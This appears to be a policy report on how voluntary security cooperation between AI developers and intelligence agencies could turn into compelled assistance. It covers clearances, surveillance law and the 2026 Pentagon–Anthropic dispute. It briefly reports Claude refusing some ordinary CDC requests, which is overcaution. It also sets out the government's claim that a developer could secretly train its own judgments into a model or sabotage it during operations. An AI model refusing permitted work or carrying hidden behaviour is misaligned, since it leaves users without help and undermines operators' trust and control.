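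Developers need to know the mix among researchers who work in the United States. In 2019, 31% of them were of American origin and 27% of Chinese origin, according to ITIF's *AI is powering the US economy but whos powering AI* (2025). MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, the forerunner of the Carnegie study, found that the combined share had grown from 58% to 75% by 2022. That was 37% American and 38% Chinese. Carnegie reports that the Chinese share then rose by four percentage points. Its other figures give a rough American share for 2025. Of all the authors, 13% were of American origin and 89% of those worked in the United States, so:

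13% × 89% ÷ 34% ≈ 34%

| Researchers at US institutions | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from the United States | 31% | 37% | about 34% |
| First degree from China | 27% | 38% | about 42% |

The 2025 sample is much larger than the earlier ones, so some of the change may come from the method.

These figures don't show how many researchers could get a clearance. A French citizen with a first degree from Stanford counts as American, and someone counted as Chinese because they studied in Beijing may have been a US citizen for years. The sample also includes professors and students, and frontier developers now publish less of their work. Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed an earlier group of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States and found that 87 were still at US institutions six years later, 41 of them in companies. Some may have become citizens in that time.

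The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) says that non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-relevant doctorates from US universities, while Lawfare says they earn the majority. Lawfare also reports that roughly 70% of college-educated technology workers in Silicon Valley were born abroad, but many of them are now citizens. These figures are consistent with non-citizens making up between a quarter and a half of a frontier developer's technical staff.

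### An example with 100 engineers

Suppose that a safety agreement required everyone who handles model weights to have a Top Secret clearance. No developer is known to have accepted such a rule. The example assumes that a developer has 100 engineers in these jobs and that nobody joins or leaves. The other assumptions are:

- **Citizenship:** 60 are US citizens, 20 are permanent residents and 20 have temporary visas.
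- **Success:** five in six citizens apply and get the clearance. The others refuse to apply, withdraw or fail, for instance because of recent drug use or close ties abroad.
- **Time:** the citizens apply on 1 January 2027 and wait the average 243 days.
- **New citizens:** four permanent residents a year complete the usual five-year wait for citizenship. Becoming a citizen takes another eight months, and the clearance eight more.

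On 1 January nobody has a clearance. By about 1 September, 50 engineers have one, although some cases would finish months earlier and others would run into 2028. The permanent residents follow slowly. By the end of 2029 only those who completed the five-year wait in the first 20 months have had time to get through both stages:

4 a year × 20/12 years × 5/6 ≈ 6 engineers

After three years, the developer has 56 engineers with clearances and 44 without. The 20 visa holders will probably wait much longer because they first need permanent residence, which can take people born in India more than a decade.

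The result depends mostly on the number of citizens. If there were 48 at the start, 40 would get clearances in the first round, and if there were 72, 60 would. Accepting Secret clearances instead would bring the average date forward to mid-July, but wouldn't make anyone else eligible.

Briefings alone would have a far smaller effect. A developer that wants to hear secret warnings may need only five or ten people with clearances, and could choose them all from employees who are citizens. The nationality rule becomes a heavy burden only if the government requires clearances for ordinary technical work.

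### What state vetting can catch, and whom it burdens

Lighter forms of state vetting, such as a pass-or-fail check of names, don't require a clearance, so they could include foreigners. The government can check applicants against intelligence records that private investigators can't see, which could help detect false identities like those Anthropic has reported.

But a check at hiring can't detect a decision someone makes later. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and began copying its AI secrets in 2022, around the time a Chinese company offered him a senior job. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a US office so that he would appear to be at work. A federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Google was better placed than a government database to notice the copied files and the false badge records. Mitch and colleagues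 also say that national security checks may miss people who are careless or who simply want money.

They also warn that incomplete or outdated records can flag innocent people. Suppose a developer submits 1,000 names, one of them a spy, and the check catches every spy but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. These numbers are invented and generous to the check, yet about 21 people would fail, roughly 20 of them innocent. If the government gives no reasons, the developer can't tell which one is the spy, so it must either take all of them off their work or ignore the warning.

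These mistakes would probably affect some staff more than others. Investigators look for ties to hostile states, so an engineer with parents in Shanghai is likely to face more questions than one with parents in Ohio. The extra scrutiny has a security reason, because a foreign government can threaten relatives within its reach. But having parents in Shanghai is not evidence of disloyalty, and a large share of the best researchers have family in China.

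The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, gives some idea of how staff might react. It was meant to stop economic espionage, but prosecutors also charged academics over undisclosed ties to China, and several of those cases collapsed. Yu Xie and colleagues later surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities, and about six in ten had thought of leaving the country. This evidence is indirect, since the researchers feared prosecution, while a developer's employees would mainly fear losing access to their work.

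AI researchers who are in demand can also leave for a rival if they object to how their company treats China. In October 2025 Yao Shunyu said he had left Anthropic for Google partly because of Anthropic's public statements about China. "I strongly disagree with the anti-China statements", he wrote, according to The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). This is only one case, and he was objecting to Anthropic's statements, not to vetting.

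If every American developer adopted the same vetting, researchers could no longer avoid it by changing employers, and some might go abroad. Carnegie found that 69% of Chinese-origin researchers worked in China in 2025, up from 57% in 2022, and gave better jobs there and tighter US visa rules as likely reasons. Many Chinese researchers already have trouble getting visas and fear that they won't be let back into the US if they travel, according to The Lowdown Blog (2025). Vetting would add to these problems, so it would be hard to tell how many of those who left did so because of it.

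Employment law limits how a developer can screen staff on its own. Mitch and colleagues point out that California bars employers from asking about criminal history on a first job application. Federal law also stops most employers from preferring citizens to permanent residents unless a law, an executive order or a government contract requires it. A developer that allowed only citizens on the team handling its model weights because of a voluntary agreement with an agency might not qualify for that exception.

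### From Project Maven to the letter of 2026

Some employees object to working with national security agencies at all. The best-known protest concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which Google supplied AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for war, and around a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed those commitments in February 2025, according to NewsGhana's *Hundreds of Google Staff Demand CEO Block Pentagon's Classified AI Access*.

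On 27 April 2026, Google employees sent another letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified work. Google was then negotiating to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. More than 600 people signed, many of them from Google DeepMind, according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* reports that they included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents. NewsGhana puts the total slightly lower and says about two-fifths of the signatories worked in the AI division and a similar share in the cloud business.

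Google signed the contract anyway. It allows the models to be used for any lawful government purpose, according to a BBC report cited in 王 (2026), *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work"). Under the contract, the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Google told the BBC that it reviews all such contracts through a consistent process and has safe channels for employees' concerns.

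Several people then left:

- **A Google director** resigned over the Pentagon contracts in June, as Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported.
- **Alex Turner**, a DeepMind researcher, had fought the deal from inside. Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, writes that senior managers had insisted Google wouldn't give in.
- **Andreas Kirsch**, an AI researcher, left DeepMind in October. He told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and to know little about them.
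- **Sofia Liguori**, a research engineer at DeepMind for three years, resigned later that month. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stresses that she objected to current military contracts, not to speculative dangers from AI.

The 2026 protest was much smaller. Nearly 5% of Google's roughly 85,000 employees supported the Maven petition, while about 0.3% of more than 180,000 supported the 2026 letter. By 2026 Google was also keener on defence work, and competitors were ready to take the contract. But a head count understates the possible harm, because a few senior researchers can matter more to a frontier developer than hundreds of other employees.

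Both protests were about military uses of AI, so they are only indirect evidence of how employees would react to an agency that helps protect their models. The 2026 letter's complaint about secrecy might still apply. The signatories argued that harmful uses of classified systems could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Employees could say the same about a red-team test whose terms and results they weren't allowed to see, especially if the testers might gain access to users' conversations.

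### Restrictions that developers impose anyway

Developers have security reasons to restrict and monitor their staff whether or not they work with an intelligence agency. According to Constantin, Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic says it vets its staff strictly, controls their access and watches for insider threats.

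Some private contracts also bind staff for life. Liguori told the BBC that in principle she may never criticise Google, and that colleagues were afraid to speak. Breaking a lifelong duty to a government is more serious because it can lead to prison, but AI researchers are already used to employers limiting what they can say and publish.

Only the burdens that an agency adds count as drawbacks of the partnership. A background check that the developer would have run anyway doesn't count, but sending the results to the government does. The citizenship rule is the largest added burden. Under its own rules, a developer can vet a Canadian engineer, limit which files she can copy and let her work on model weights, but it can't get her a US clearance however much it trusts her.

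## Legal powers that can turn voluntary help into an order

The government keeps what it has learned about a developer even if the developer stops attending briefings and lets its employees' clearances lapse. The worry is that voluntary help will lead to compelled assistance, which is help that a legal order requires a company to give the government. The conditions OpenAI set for closer ties in 2025 suggest that it shares this worry.

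Suppose a developer works with NSA to find Chinese hackers among its users. Its engineers write a program that searches conversations for suspicious requests and sends matches to the agency. NSA now knows the developer can do this and has a working channel for the results. If the government later orders a search for something else, the developer can no longer argue that it would need months to build the tool.

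The government could use any of the powers in the table below against a developer that had turned down every meeting with NSA. Cooperation therefore adds to the risk from these powers only if it makes an order more likely or harder to resist.

| Power | Who issues the order | What it can demand | Secrecy | Where to challenge it | Does it reach AI developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 directive | Attorney General and Director of National Intelligence | Communications of targeted foreigners abroad | Secret | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Probably, for chat services |
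| National security letter | FBI | Customers' names, addresses, length of service and billing records | Usually secret | Federal court | Probably, for account details |
| All Writs Act order | Federal judge, at the government's request | Technical help with an existing warrant or order | Sometimes sealed | The same court, then appeal | Probably |
| Defense Production Act order | President, or a department acting for him | Goods and services ahead of other customers; information | Usually open | Federal court | Plausibly, even for models |
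| British technical capability notice | Home Secretary, with a judge's approval | The ability to intercept or decrypt data when a warrant arrives | Secret | Government review, then a special tribunal | Plausibly, for chat services |

The last column is partly guesswork, since courts have published very little on how these powers apply to AI models.

### Section 702 and Yahoo's secret challenge

Under Section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve their procedures for collecting foreigners' communications. Once the court agrees, the two officials can send directives to American companies for up to a year without asking a judge to approve each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

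The directives can go only to an "electronic communication service provider". The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that even before 2024 this category included telephone companies, email services and firms that store or process data for the public. A company that runs a chatbot fits the last description fairly well. In April 2024 Congress added any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications, but exempted places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, told Congress that the change let the government compel help from a "dizzying range" of companies (Goitein (2026)).

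The new wording may matter most to a frontier developer because of the companies it relies on. A firm that runs the data centre may have access to the servers even though it doesn't run the chatbot. The government could serve a directive on that firm, and the developer might never find out. Whichever company receives it, the government can use a directive to demand a target's communications and the technical help needed to collect them. A directive gives the government no obvious claim to model weights, because they aren't anyone's communications.

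Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but its directives are still in force. In March, the court had reportedly approved another year of collection, and companies must obey existing directives until they expire. Companies also remain protected from lawsuits and can still challenge a directive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

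Congress may revive the law before then. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes an attempt to attach it to the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority, which would probably reform it, could take office. Another bill would narrow the definition of a provider and require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. The warrant requirement would not protect a developer's foreign customers, who could still become targets.

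Yahoo's experience shows how hard it is to refuse. In 2007 the company received directives under the Protect America Act, a temporary law that preceded Section 702. It refused to comply, arguing that the searches were unconstitutional. The government took Yahoo to the surveillance court, which ruled against it on 25 April 2008. Yahoo held out while it appealed, so the government asked the court to fine it at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. After n weeks the total would have been:

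$1.75 million × (2ⁿ − 1)

After twelve weeks, the threatened fine would have totalled about $7.2 billion, more than Yahoo's revenue in 2007. Yahoo began to comply in May and lost its appeal on 22 August. The appeal court published a censored ruling in January 2009 that did not name Yahoo. The public learned the company's name in 2013 and the size of the fine in September 2014.

The temporary law expired in February 2008, during the case, but the surveillance court held that directives issued before the expiry still bound the company. A developer that received a Section 702 directive before June 2026 would therefore be unlikely to escape it by citing the lapse.

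### National security letters

The FBI can send a national security letter without asking a judge. It can use the version for communications companies to demand a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records, but not the content of messages. The FBI could therefore use a letter to find out who owns a chatbot account, but would need another legal power to read the conversations.

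The letter usually forbids the company to tell the customer or the public about it. A company can ask a federal court to cancel the letter or lift the ban, but this can take years. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a letter in 2004 and couldn't speak freely about it until 2015.

Almost any company with paying customers has their names and bills, so it can't claim that finding them is impossible, whether or not it has ever worked with an agency.

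### The All Writs Act and a locked iPhone

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders needed to enforce their existing ones. If a judge has issued a warrant to search a phone and nobody can open it, prosecutors can ask the court to make the manufacturer help. They can't use the Act alone to gather intelligence, because the order has to support a case or warrant already before the court.

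The Supreme Court considered the limits of such orders in 1977, when it upheld one against New York Telephone. The company had refused to provide lines the FBI needed to record the numbers dialled from two telephones in a gambling investigation. The court upheld the order because the company was closely connected to the matter, the work was a small burden and the FBI couldn't do the recording without the company's help. The judges also noted that the company regularly used the same kind of recording device itself, for purposes such as checking bills and detecting fraud, so a company's existing practices can help justify an order against it.

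Apple had a better case in 2016. On 16 February a magistrate judge in California ordered it to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino. Apple had already given the FBI data from its servers and advice from its engineers. But the phone could erase its contents after ten wrong passcodes, and Apple would have had to write a new version of its operating system without that protection. Apple estimated that this would take six to ten employees two to four weeks.

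Apple refused, arguing that the software would endanger other customers and that the court had no power to make it write code. On 28 March the FBI dropped the case because an outside party had helped it open the phone. No appeal court ruled on Apple's arguments.

Apple was fighting a similar case in Brooklyn over an older iPhone, which it could open without writing new software. Prosecutors pointed out that Apple had complied with such orders at least 70 times before it objected. On 29 February Magistrate Judge James Orenstein still refused to issue the order, finding that the All Writs Act didn't give him the power to do so. Another judge might have given Apple's past help more weight.

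An AI developer could receive an order to write software that recovers a suspect's conversations. It could argue, as Apple did in California, that the government was asking it to create something new. But if it had already written such software for the NSA, its position would look more like New York Telephone's.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 could plausibly apply to a model itself. The President can require a company to accept a government order and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. He must consider the order necessary for national defence and find the company capable of filling it. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000.

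The Act also lets the government demand information. President Biden used this power in October 2023 to make developers report on their most powerful models and the results of their safety tests. President Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

It isn't settled whether the government could use the Act to make a developer supply a model without its safeguards. The Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in early 2026. The Commerce Department's rules let a company turn down an order for something it doesn't supply, or for something it makes only for its own use and hasn't filled an order for in the past two years.

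These exceptions could protect a developer's unreleased models, but the developer might lose them by selling such a model to an agency. Such a sale is the clearest legal route from voluntary help to compulsion, although no court is known to have applied the rules to an AI model. Free access for safety testing may not count as filling an order, and a briefing certainly doesn't. A developer that shares a special version of its model with government testers would still be wise to avoid the word "sale" in the agreement.

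### British notices and Apple's encrypted backups

Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to be able to help when a warrant arrives. A Judicial Commissioner (a senior judge who oversees surveillance) must approve the decision. The notice can make a company keep the ability to remove encryption it applied itself, and it can bind companies outside Britain.

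Notices apply to "telecommunications operators", a term that the Home Office's *Notices regime code of practice* (2025) interprets broadly enough to include cloud services. A company that offers a chatbot to British users would probably qualify. A technical capability notice could then require the company to make users' conversations accessible, but it would be poorly suited to demanding the model's weights.

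The Home Secretary can also give a national security notice, which might go further. It can require an operator in Britain to provide services that help an intelligence agency work more effectively, and access to a powerful model could count as such a service. But the Home Secretary can't use such a notice mainly to obtain something that requires a warrant.

The code partly supports the fear that friendly contact leads to an order. Officials, including intelligence agency staff, talk early to companies likely to receive a technical capability notice, and "prepare them for the possibility of receiving a notice". Before the Home Secretary issues one, the two sides must also discuss the design of the system the company would build. A company that uses these talks to explain how its network works helps the government write a notice the company can carry out. It can also object to the cost or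 say that the plan won't work.

Some of the security help that agencies offer voluntarily can become compulsory under a notice. A company that receives one may have to vet staff, commission independent security tests and follow guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre. These duties mainly protect the system for intercepting communications, so a developer could take on many of the burdens of security help but gain little extra protection for its model weights.

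British law also weakens the defence that compliance is impossible. An operator doesn't have to take steps that aren't reasonably practicable. But if it has been given a notice, what is practicable is judged as though it had already met all its obligations, according to the Act's text as reproduced by GUARDINT, a database on surveillance oversight. So a company that ignores an order to build a decryption tool can't later refuse a warrant because it has no tool.

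Apple received its first notice in January 2025. At the time, it offered Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts iCloud backups so that Apple can't read them. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* describes a tribunal document that set out the notice's terms as assumed facts. Apple would have to be able to disclose iCloud data from users anywhere in the world, including those who hadn't turned on the setting. The police and intelligence agencies would still need warrants to obtain it.

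In February 2025 Apple withdrew the setting from Britain without giving a reason. The Record pointed out that if the reason was a notice, the law would have barred Apple from saying so. In March Apple took the government to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but on 7 April the tribunal named both sides.

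American politicians objected to the notice, and on 19 August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. Britain reportedly issued another notice in September, this time excluding American users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed. *Apple launches new legal challenge to UK attempt to access encrypted user data* (Henrys, 2026) reported that Apple filed a second claim in July 2026 and confirmed it without further comment.

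The Home Office still refused to confirm that it had given Apple a notice. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal's judges ruled that confirming it would not damage national security (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). They also found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers about the notice, according to *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The notice's contents remain secret for now.

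The full hearing should take place in the first half of 2027. Apple argues, among other things, that the government can't use the power to regulate the security a company offers its customers. If Apple wins on that point, AI developers would have a stronger argument for offering encryption that even they can't remove. British users still can't turn on Advanced Data Protection, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*.

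Other companies had little chance to influence the first case. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* notes that the tribunal refused to let WhatsApp join it. A developer that expects a similar notice may have to wait until it receives one to challenge it.

### Qwest's refusal

Joseph Nacchio, the former chief executive of the telephone company Qwest, claimed that the NSA withheld valuable contracts to punish the company for refusing to cooperate. He said the agency had asked Qwest for help at a meeting in February 2001, more than six months before the September 11 attacks, and that he refused because he thought the request was illegal.

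Nacchio had a strong reason to make this claim. In April 2007 a jury convicted him of insider trading for selling shares when he knew Qwest was likely to miss its financial targets. He argued that he had expected secret government contracts to bring in more revenue. Court papers describing his account of the meeting became public that October, and his conviction survived an appeal in 2009.

Newspapers reported in 2006 that Qwest refused to give the NSA its customers' call records, so the refusal has some support beyond Nacchio's word. The alleged retaliation has much less support. No public NSA document links the lost contracts to the refusal, and Qwest's serious financial problems could have put buyers off. The government's measures against Anthropic in 2026 are much better documented.

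If Nacchio was right, Qwest's case would also be an argument for accepting security help. Developers who avoid the agencies for fear of compulsion assume that keeping their distance is safer, but a company that expects punishment for refusing may decide that a limited partnership is less risky.

### Whether earlier help makes an order more likely

No public case shows that a government compelled a company because the company had volunteered help. Nothing public suggests that Yahoo volunteered for the programme before it received its directives. Britain's notice to Apple doesn't show this either. After the November ruling, a government spokesperson said Apple had been helping the police and intelligence agencies "for several years, in accordance with the law", according to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*, but much of that help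 was probably a response to legal demands.

There is better evidence that earlier help can make an order harder to resist. The Supreme Court took account of New York Telephone's use of recording devices, and the Defense Production Act rules distinguish companies that have recently supplied a product from those that haven't. But a judge may also ignore such a history, as in the Brooklyn ruling. Apple's 70 earlier unlockings are imperfect evidence about voluntary help because they followed court orders.

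Governments also seem to act when they are about to lose access they are used to. Apple could read its customers' backups until it offered an encrypted option, and the British notice followed. In the United States, telephone companies had long helped the police tap lines, but new digital equipment was making this harder. In 1994, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which required the companies to build wiretapping into their networks. A developer that gives an agency regular access and later withdraws it might provoke the same response.

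The closest example of voluntary help becoming compulsory comes from the years after September 11. The Bush administration began collecting communications outside the normal surveillance law, with help from telephone companies. The programme became public in 2005, and the administration then sought the surveillance court's approval. In 2007 Congress let the government issue directives requiring companies to help. The Congressional Research Service traces this change to the exposure of the programme and the administration's complaint that individual court orders took too much work. The telephone companies' earlier cooperation may have shown officials what was possible, but Yahoo, which was not one of those companies, also received a directive.

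Compulsion had an advantage for the telephone companies. Customers were suing them over the secret programme, and in 2008 Congress protected them from those lawsuits. Carriers still value that protection. In April 2026 some warned that they might stop collecting data if Section 702 lapsed, because they feared liability, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026).

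Even a complete list of secret orders might not show whether cooperating voluntarily makes a company more likely to receive one. British officials talk early to companies they expect to compel, so contact would often come before an order without causing it. A proper test would compare similar companies that had and hadn't cooperated, but there are too few frontier developers for that.

The risk also varies with the kind of help. A threat briefing adds almost none. A red-team test shows the agency where the developer stores conversations, which would help officials write a precise order. A permanent channel for searching user data, or a special version of a model, is much riskier because the government could ask for more of something that already works.

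### Whether cooperation earns influence

Some developers may cooperate because they expect to gain influence over the rules. Officials who don't understand how a model stores conversations could write an order that is needlessly expensive to follow or exposes other users, and an engineer they already trust might talk them out of it. The British code requires the Home Secretary to consider a company's objections before issuing a notice, and a company that officials know well may find it easier to persuade them.

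The 1994 law offers some support. Congress authorised $500 million to help telephone companies with the cost and let industry bodies write technical standards. Companies didn't have to decrypt messages that customers had encrypted themselves. But because these companies owned the networks the police wanted to tap, Congress would have had to listen to them even if they had been less cooperative.

Companies have also gained influence by resisting governments. Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn went to court in 2013 for the right to publish how many national security orders they received, and in January 2014 the government let them publish approximate numbers. Apple's refusal in 2025 won it support from the US government. According to a letter from two members of Congress that Carmichael and colleagues quote, Britain allowed Apple to brief the US Attorney General and Vice President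 but forbade it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

A developer can lobby for better laws without admitting a red team, so gaining influence is only a modest reason to accept security help. That influence is most valuable for technical details that Congress and the courts are unlikely to examine. Several developers could also negotiate those details together, which would reduce the risk that officials single out a developer that objects.

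### What protects a developer

A company is best protected when it doesn't hold the data the government wants. In October 2026 the messaging service Signal answered a subpoena in a criminal case with only the date an account was created and the date it last connected. It had nothing else to hand over, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* explains. Anthropic gets some of the same protection when business customers store their own conversations.

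Promising to delete data later protects it less from legal orders than never storing it. In May 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and others. OpenAI said the order didn't affect business customers with zero data retention, because it didn't store their conversations.

AI developers can't fully imitate Signal. Their models normally have to read users' text, so a directive could require a developer to copy a target's new conversations as they arrive. The encryption method OpenAI is testing might prevent this, but a notice in Britain might then require the developer to keep a way of removing the encryption. Apple responded by withdrawing its own encryption feature in Britain, which kept its promise not to build a back door but left British customers with less protection.

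An agency's promise not to read users' conversations protects them much less than the developer not having the conversations at all. If NSA agrees not to read them during a red-team test, the FBI can still seek an order for them later, and NSA may also be able to collect some of them under Section 702. A contract binds the parties to a particular project, but it can't cancel powers that Congress has given the government.

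Official assurances about how the government will use a law are weak for a similar reason. In 2024 the Justice Department told Congress that it would apply the wider provider definition only to the type of company at issue in an earlier secret court case. The law contains no such limit, and a later Attorney General could interpret it differently.

Contracts are more useful for controlling what remains when the help ends. A developer can require the agency to return technical documents and remove its software. The developer can also close the agency's accounts and delete any special versions of its models. If the government later orders the same access, the developer will have to rebuild it and can again argue that the work would be slow and expensive.

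## The US government's measures against Anthropic in 2026

A developer can write limits into its contract, but a government customer may later demand that it remove them. Anthropic refused such a demand in February 2026, and the Trump administration then told federal agencies to stop using its models and declared the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute was over how the military could use a model it had bought, not over protecting Anthropic from spies, so it is only indirect evidence about government help with security. It is still the best-documented case of a government acting against a frontier developer it had worked with closely, because lawsuits made many emails and internal memos public.

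### Two years of classified work

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Defence contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government.

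The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. The Pentagon and the government's purchasing agency also approved Claude at the highest cloud security levels for unclassified data. The Pentagon's records from before 2 March 2026 contain no mention of a supply-chain risk from Anthropic.

By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for military customers let them use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't enforce these limits by technical means, because it couldn't see what the Pentagon asked the model. Claude Gov gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the scoring program couldn't block anything.

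### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

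Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons. He also thought that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may lawfully buy many commercial records about Americans, and a capable model could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people. A clause that only requires lawful use would not prevent this.

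Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The private emails stayed respectful, but both sides argued in public. Amodei published an essay on AI-enabled surveillance in January, and newspapers reported on the disagreement, citing unnamed sources.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, the law on priority government orders, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

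These threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was dangerous to national security and the other that it was essential. The government never carried out the second threat. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, a note to their law firm's clients, that the designation itself appeared to be a step back from that threat.

### The president's order and the designations

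Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help during the phase-out.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". This ban would have reached far beyond military work. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* replied that the law could restrict only the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts.

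The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei noted that the letter was narrower than Hegseth's post and promised to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during the transition. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked internal message in which he had attacked the Pentagon and OpenAI.

On the morning the letter arrived, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier he had signed a memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat.

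The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, which led to separate lawsuits with opposite results.

| | 10 USC 3252 | 41 USC 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" an information-technology product |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
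| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two judges to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in November 2026 | Designation cancelled | Designation in force; Anthropic seeking a rehearing |

### What each side argued

Michael's four-page memo contained the government's whole written justification. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it had no access to a model once the Pentagon installed it. An installed model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can only replace it by training a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government produced no evidence against this and dropped its claim.

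The government then argued that Anthropic could secretly train its own moral and policy judgments into a model before delivering it. Whitford (2026) reported in *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation* that the department's appeal brief made a similar case. This argument is harder to disprove, because no set of tests can show how a model will behave in every situation. But the same is true of OpenAI's and Google's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of this kind. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic in particular.

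Some of the Pentagon's reasons for distrusting Anthropic came from ordinary dealings between a supplier and its customer. Michael wrote that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon could call them to request an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but Michael took it as evidence that the company wanted a veto.

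Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The executive had spoken to a contractor, and the record doesn't show whether the concern was moral, legal or technical. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

The government also cited problems at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused some requests in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had never affected a government mission.

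### Why the courts disagreed

Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the first designation on 26 March, but not the second designation. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The government appealed a week later, as AP (2026) reported, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court had ruled.

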